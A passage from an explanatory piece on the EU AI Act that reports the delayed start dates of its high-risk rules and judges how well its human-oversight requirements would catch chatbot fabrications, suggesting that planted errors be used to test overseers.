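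These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Even then, the duty will not cover most of the fabrications that have caused trouble so far. General chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk category, and the category's legal research provision covers tools for judges rather than lawyers. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias resembles a general warning, and general warnings have done little for readers in experiments. The competence requirement is more useful because it bears directly on q. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so an organization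 could appoint a qualified person who catches very little because they have only thirty seconds per case. Planting known errors among the cases would show whether the oversight works.
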